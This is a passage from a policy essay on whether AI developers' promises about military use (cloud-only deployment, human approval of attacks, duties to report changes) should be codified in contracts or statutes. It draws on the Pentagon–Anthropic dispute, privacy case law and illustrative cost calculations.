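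The draft's weak point is the word "reviewed", because it doesn't define how much review is enough. An officer could approve 200 targets in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each, and although this pace would be visible in the records, the draft has no standard for judging it. Setting a minimum time or listing evidence the officer must see would help, though a minimum time could do harm when soldiers are under attack. The outcome rule would also forbid a defensive system that uses one of these models to shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The parties might reasonably want an exception for such systems, which they would have to define narrowly enough to exclude attacks on people.

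The draft fails if OpenAI signs a separate contract with an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon or with a foreign military. The new customer has promised nothing, and OpenAI's promise covers only the models it supplies to the Pentagon. OpenAI therefore has no duty to give notice, and the Inspector has no right to examine the new customer's records.

The gap would narrow if the contract also said, "The Developer shall not supply a Model to any other customer for military or intelligence use except on terms at least as strict as parts 3 to 6." OpenAI would then break its contract with the Pentagon by selling the models elsewhere on looser terms. But the Pentagon would have little reason to complain about a sale to an ally or another American agency, and the people the models might endanger could not enforce the contract. To bind every customer without relying on the Pentagon to object,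 the outcome rule would have to be in a statute or in a licence the developer needs to operate.

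## Should the claim be written into a binding rule?

The drafted clause protects nobody until a developer signs it or a legislature turns it into law. The main argument for signing starts from the developer's own claim:

1. If a system truly cannot cause a harm, its developer gives up little by promising that it will not.
2. Systems change, so a claim that is true today may become false.
3. A binding promise still applies after the change.
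4. So a developer that is confident in its claim should sign.

It is tempting to add that a developer that refuses to sign must expect the harmful use to become possible.

The first two premises are in tension. If OpenAI's models could never power an autonomous weapon, the company would lose nothing by making the promise, but the promise would protect nobody. The promise is useful only if the models might one day be able to power such a weapon, and in that case OpenAI might lose business by keeping its word.

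### What the promise costs

A simple formula captures this:

```
cost of promising = chance that the use becomes possible × value of that use + legal cost
```

The value is the profit the developer would make from the use. The legal cost includes lawyers' fees, record-keeping and the risk of a lawsuit over a promise the developer thinks it has kept.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that putting a model on armed drones would earn a developer $100 million and that the legal cost is $0.5 million. One developer sees a 2% chance that this becomes possible during the contract, and another sees a 30% chance:

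```
 2% × $100 million + $0.5 million = $2.5 million
30% × $100 million + $0.5 million = $30.5 million
```

If the customer offers $5 million extra for the promise, the developer that expects little change will sign and the other will refuse. At that price, a developer will refuse only if it privately puts the chance above 4.5%, so the customer can infer this from a refusal.

The formula assumes that the developer cares only about money. A developer that would never sell the system for that use loses only the legal cost, however likely the change is. It may even gain, because it can point to the signed promise if a powerful customer later presses it to change its mind.

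### What a refusal shows

In practice a refusal is harder to interpret, because the legal cost may be large. Suppose the customer proposes the words "the developer's models shall not contribute to autonomous weapons". The developer might break that promise if a model translated a commander's spoken orders or summarised a drone's repair manual. If this vagueness raised the legal cost to $10 million, the developer that sees only a 2% chance would face a total cost of $12 million, and would turn down the $5 million even though it believes its own claim.

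Clearer wording makes a refusal more informative. Suppose the customer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be confident in its claim or to doubt it, and that 90% of developers with doubts would refuse to sign. If vague wording also leads 40% of confident developers to refuse, a developer that refuses has a 69% chance of having doubts (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4)). If clear wording cuts the 40% to 10%, that chance rises to 90%. These numbers are made up too, but the example gives a reason to offer a narrow clause before drawing conclusions. The customer can also ask for a counter-offer. A developer that dislikes the wording can suggest something better, while one that wants to keep the use open will probably reject every version.

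The customer may also be the one refusing a binding promise. On 9 January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions and lost its place as a supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals ruling puts other firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. So if OpenAI's contract contains no promise to stay in the cloud, either OpenAI or the Pentagon may not have wanted one, and the published excerpts don't show which.

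Customers, too, give up little by promising not to do something they have no plans to do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told Pirate Wires (2026) that mass surveillance is "not our business". If so, Anthropic's ban on it would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Michael also defended the Pentagon's use of commercially obtained data, which a broad ban might have restricted. By the time he spoke, OpenAI had announced that its own contract banned surveillance, including surveillance using purchased data. This suggests that the Pentagon refused Anthropic's ban at least partly because of the ban's wording or because it distrusted Anthropic.

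### Practical limits that technology removed

In earlier disputes about the internet and privacy, lawyers worked out much of the case for codifying. Lessig argued that when a government does not regulate code, people are still regulated, but programmers and their employers decide how. The public, in his view, can only choose whether to have a say in those decisions.

Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) extended this to protections that nobody had designed. American court files are public and often contain social security numbers and financial details. When the files were on paper, a snoop had to visit the records office, request them and read through thousands of pages. This effort protected people's privacy about as well as a law would have. Courts removed that protection when they put searchable files online, although nobody had repealed a law.

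Surden calls such obstacles latent structural constraints, meaning that they happen to follow from the state of technology. A fence, by contrast, is an explicit constraint because somebody built it to keep people out. OpenAI's cloud limit is a mixture of the two, since the company chose it but large models also do not fit on a drone's small computer.

Five years later, Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *US v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for four weeks. Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for that long had required a large team, so the police rarely did it. He thought the best response to dramatic technological change might be legislation, and gave the example of wiretapping, which Congress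 had regulated in detail.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated how much the practical protection had been worth.

| Method of following a car or phone for 28 days | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company (Sprint) | $0.04 | $30 |

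The GPS total is $200 for two agents to install and remove the tracker, plus $40 for a month's service. Covert pursuit by car cost 770 times as much. The estimates leave out the price of equipment and the time agents spend studying the results, but these are unlikely to close such a large gap.

Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new tracking method as an invasion of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. GPS easily meets that threshold and the beeper doesn't, which fits the court's earlier decisions to allow beepers on public roads. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. But because a drop in cost triggers the rule, it also covers devices that nobody has invented yet.

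This history supports the premise that systems change, and it shows that people can lose a protection they never knew they relied on. It gives weaker support for writing rules in advance. In *Jones*, the court could apply the Fourth Amendment, a constitutional ban on unreasonable searches that was more than 200 years old. No equally broad and settled rule covers what an AI developer may build.

### Design, outcome or notice

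The debate about codifying runs together three different rules:

- A rule about the design, such as "the developer shall run the model only in its data centres".
- A rule about the outcome, such as "nobody shall use the model to attack a target without an officer's approval".
- A duty to report change, such as "the developer shall give 90 days' notice before running the model anywhere else".

The justices in *Jones* disagreed in a similar way. All nine thought the police had carried out a search, but the majority based this on the physical act of attaching a device to the car. Alito objected that such a rule would do nothing if the government required carmakers to build trackers into every car. He looked at the outcome, long-term monitoring, so his approach would cover any method. But it was vaguer, because he said four weeks was too long and declined to say exactly where the limit was.

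The three rules also cost a developer very different amounts. In the made-up example, suppose running models on devices would also allow harmless uses worth $200 million, such as translation on phones with no signal. A rule about the design would block those uses too. Suppose also that giving notice and running new tests costs $1 million if the change happens.

| Rule | What the developer loses if the change happens | Cost at a 2% chance | Cost at a 30% chance |
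|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $300 million | $6.5 million | $90.5 million |
| Outcome | $100 million | $2.5 million | $30.5 million |
| Duty to report | $1 million | $0.52 million | $0.8 million |

The argument that a rule would burden the developer little is therefore strongest for a duty to report. Even a developer that expects to change its system can easily report the change, so refusing this duty is more suspicious than refusing the other two. But a report can prevent harm only if someone who receives it has the power to act.

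The next table shows how strongly five objections apply to each rule when a single company accepts it in a contract.

| Objection | Design | Outcome | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules freeze designs | Strongly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Technical rules grow obsolete | Strongly | Somewhat, because people will dispute the words | Somewhat, if the list of changes is too short |
| A promise without checks gives false comfort | Somewhat, because the barrier works while it is in place | Strongly | Strongly |
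| Suppliers should not limit an elected government | Somewhat | Strongly | Weakly |
| Work moves to less careful rivals | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly |

### Rules that freeze designs

A rule about a system's design can block good changes along with dangerous ones. For instance, Python's guarantee about dictionary order rules out faster designs that don't preserve it. A cloud-only rule would prohibit the phone translator.

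The best reply is Surden's point that practical barriers are also badly targeted. The effort of searching paper court files presumably discouraged historians as well as snoops. A law that replaces such a barrier can forbid just the harmful conduct. Under a rule about the outcome, a developer could put its model on phones, drones or anything else, as long as nobody used it to attack people without approval.

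A design rule is still justified for some harms. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the Food and Drug Administration insisted on a hardware interlock rather than accept a promise that the software would work. If it had only prohibited overdoses, it might not have learned of a violation until a patient was injured. Requiring a particular design makes the most sense when the harm is sudden and irreversible and engineers already know a barrier that works.

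### Technical rules that grow obsolete

Michael has made this objection himself, about a Biden administration executive order on AI. He described it as regulating anyone who used more than a certain amount of computing. He complained that people would "just use less compute" and that America would lose to China, in an interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a military blog post that sides with him.

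The US government's repeated revisions of its chip thresholds support his point, and so do the old eavesdropping cases that Alito described in *Jones*. For decades, the Supreme Court treated eavesdropping as a search only if the police physically intruded on someone's property. In 1928 it allowed wiretaps because the police had placed them in the street. It later allowed a listening device on the outer wall of an office. But in 1961 it objected to a microphone that officers had pushed through a shared wall, because the tip touched a heating duct next door. The harm was much the same each time, but a few inches' difference in where the device was placed could change the result. The court abandoned the test in 1967.

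A regulator can revise a number much faster than that if revising it is part of its job. The incentive to avoid a threshold also depends on what happens above it. A company might redesign a chip to escape a sales ban, but it is less likely to build a weaker model to avoid writing a report. More efficient training methods are a harder problem, because a developer that uses them may fall below the threshold without trying to. A computing threshold therefore works better alongside a test of what the model can do.

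### Promises that nobody checks

Mulligan defended OpenAI's reliance on technical controls over contract clauses, and Surden's analysis supports her up to a point. A car that can't go faster than 100 miles an hour enforces its own limit, whereas a driver can break a speed limit and hope to get away with it. Surden cites the standard economic account of what deters such a driver, which amounts to:

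```
expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty
```

Suppose a developer could earn the $100 million from the earlier example by secretly breaking its promise. If the chance of detection is 10%, the chance of enforcement is 50% and the penalty is $50 million, the expected penalty is only $2.5 million. Good inspectors and a determined regulator might raise both chances to 90%, but the expected penalty would still be only $40.5 million. Even with those chances, the penalty would have to exceed about $123 million to make breaking the promise unprofitable. A clause that nobody checks can also do harm if the public stops asking questions because of it.

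But a developer can use both engineering and a promise. Surden gives the example of a landowner protected by both a fence and a trespass law, which still applies if someone takes down the fence. Engineering claims can give false comfort too. Anthropic, for example, found that its supposedly isolated tests were connected to the internet. The objection is a good reason to pay for inspections, especially under rules about outcomes and duties to report, because neither physically stops anyone.

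### Suppliers and an elected government

Michael's main complaint about Anthropic was that a private company should not decide how the military fights. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and found 25 pages of restrictions in Anthropic's contract. According to Pirate Wires, he said they prohibited using Claude to plan "kinetic strikes" (attacks with weapons such as bombs and missiles).

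He then spent three months going through scenarios with the company. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too many for people to stop, but an AI system could shoot them down with a laser. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception for this. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. He said Anthropic suggested the Pentagon call whenever it needed an exception. Anthropic has called this account "patently false", but Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it.

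His broader argument doesn't depend on who is right about the phone call. He said, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," and added that he couldn't predict the future. In the interview on CDR Salamander, he also said that Boeing and Lockheed don't tell the Pentagon where it can fly the planes it buys. The blog compares Anthropic's terms to the war in Afghanistan, where some countries sent troops but did not let them leave their bases, so commanders had to plan around each country's rules. These objections rest on a serious democratic principle, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the chief executive of an AI company.

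Several facts make the complaint a less accurate description of the dispute. By the end, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and insisted on only two, so the 25 pages describe where the talks began. Michael also said that Anthropic was open to automated missile defence. A general exception for shooting down incoming missiles and drones would have covered both of his scenarios without any phone calls. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the original restrictions were in force.

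The comparison with aircraft also helps Anthropic in one respect, because a manufacturer that knows its plane is unsafe above a certain altitude is expected to tell the buyer. In January 2026 Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. This reason explains the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance, which Anthropic also defended on principle.

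A supplier's terms restrict what a government can do with one product, but the government can buy another. Bloomberg Government reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model. Amodei had also offered to help it switch. Officials gave different accounts of how realistic this was. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", while Michael later said that it had depended on a single vendor at the time and needed time to bring in others. Both may be right, since the other companies had contracts but Claude was already running on classified systems. The objection is stronger when a supplier has no ready substitute, because the supplier then has real power over a government.

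"All lawful uses" does not fully settle who should decide, either. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues ask who interprets the law when the military and a company disagree, and point out that there are few laws specifically about military AI. Any use that no law prohibits would count as lawful.

Michael's argument is strong against letting companies set the limits, but it doesn't apply to limits set by Congress, which is also elected. Alito thought a legislature was well placed to "draw detailed lines" and balance privacy against public safety, and a legislature is also well placed to draw such lines for weapons. If Congress required human approval for attacks on people, with an exception for missile defence, no company would be overruling the government. A duty to report is even less of a problem, because it leaves the decision with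 the officials who receive the report.

### Work that moves to rivals

A company that accepts a strict limit may lose the work to one that doesn't, and the public may end up no safer. Dorsey and colleagues note that companies that turn down military uses may be replaced. For example, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic refused, although OpenAI says its own limits are at least as strong.

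How much one company's promise protects the public therefore depends on how far its model is ahead of the alternatives. If the lead is large, a customer that wants the forbidden use has to wait or accept a worse product. If three rivals sell something just as good, the promise mainly changes which company gets paid, so the benefit to everyone else shrinks while the developer's cost in the formula stays the same.

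A promise can still influence what other companies and governments do. Dorsey and colleagues warn that if Anthropic gave up its limits under pressure, other defence suppliers might conclude that responsible design was bad for business, and international talks on autonomous weapons might lose momentum. This is plausible, but other suppliers also saw Anthropic keep its limits and lose its largest military customer, which could discourage them from doing the same.

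A statute deals with this objection much better than a contract because it applies to every company in the country. American developers could no longer compete for military work by dropping the restriction. But the statute would not bind Chinese developers or foreign armed forces. After nearly a decade of talks at the United Nations, governments still disagreed in early 2026 on whether binding rules for autonomous weapons were necessary. A country worried about falling behind could start with a duty to report, which would burden its developers little even if no foreign rival had to do the same.
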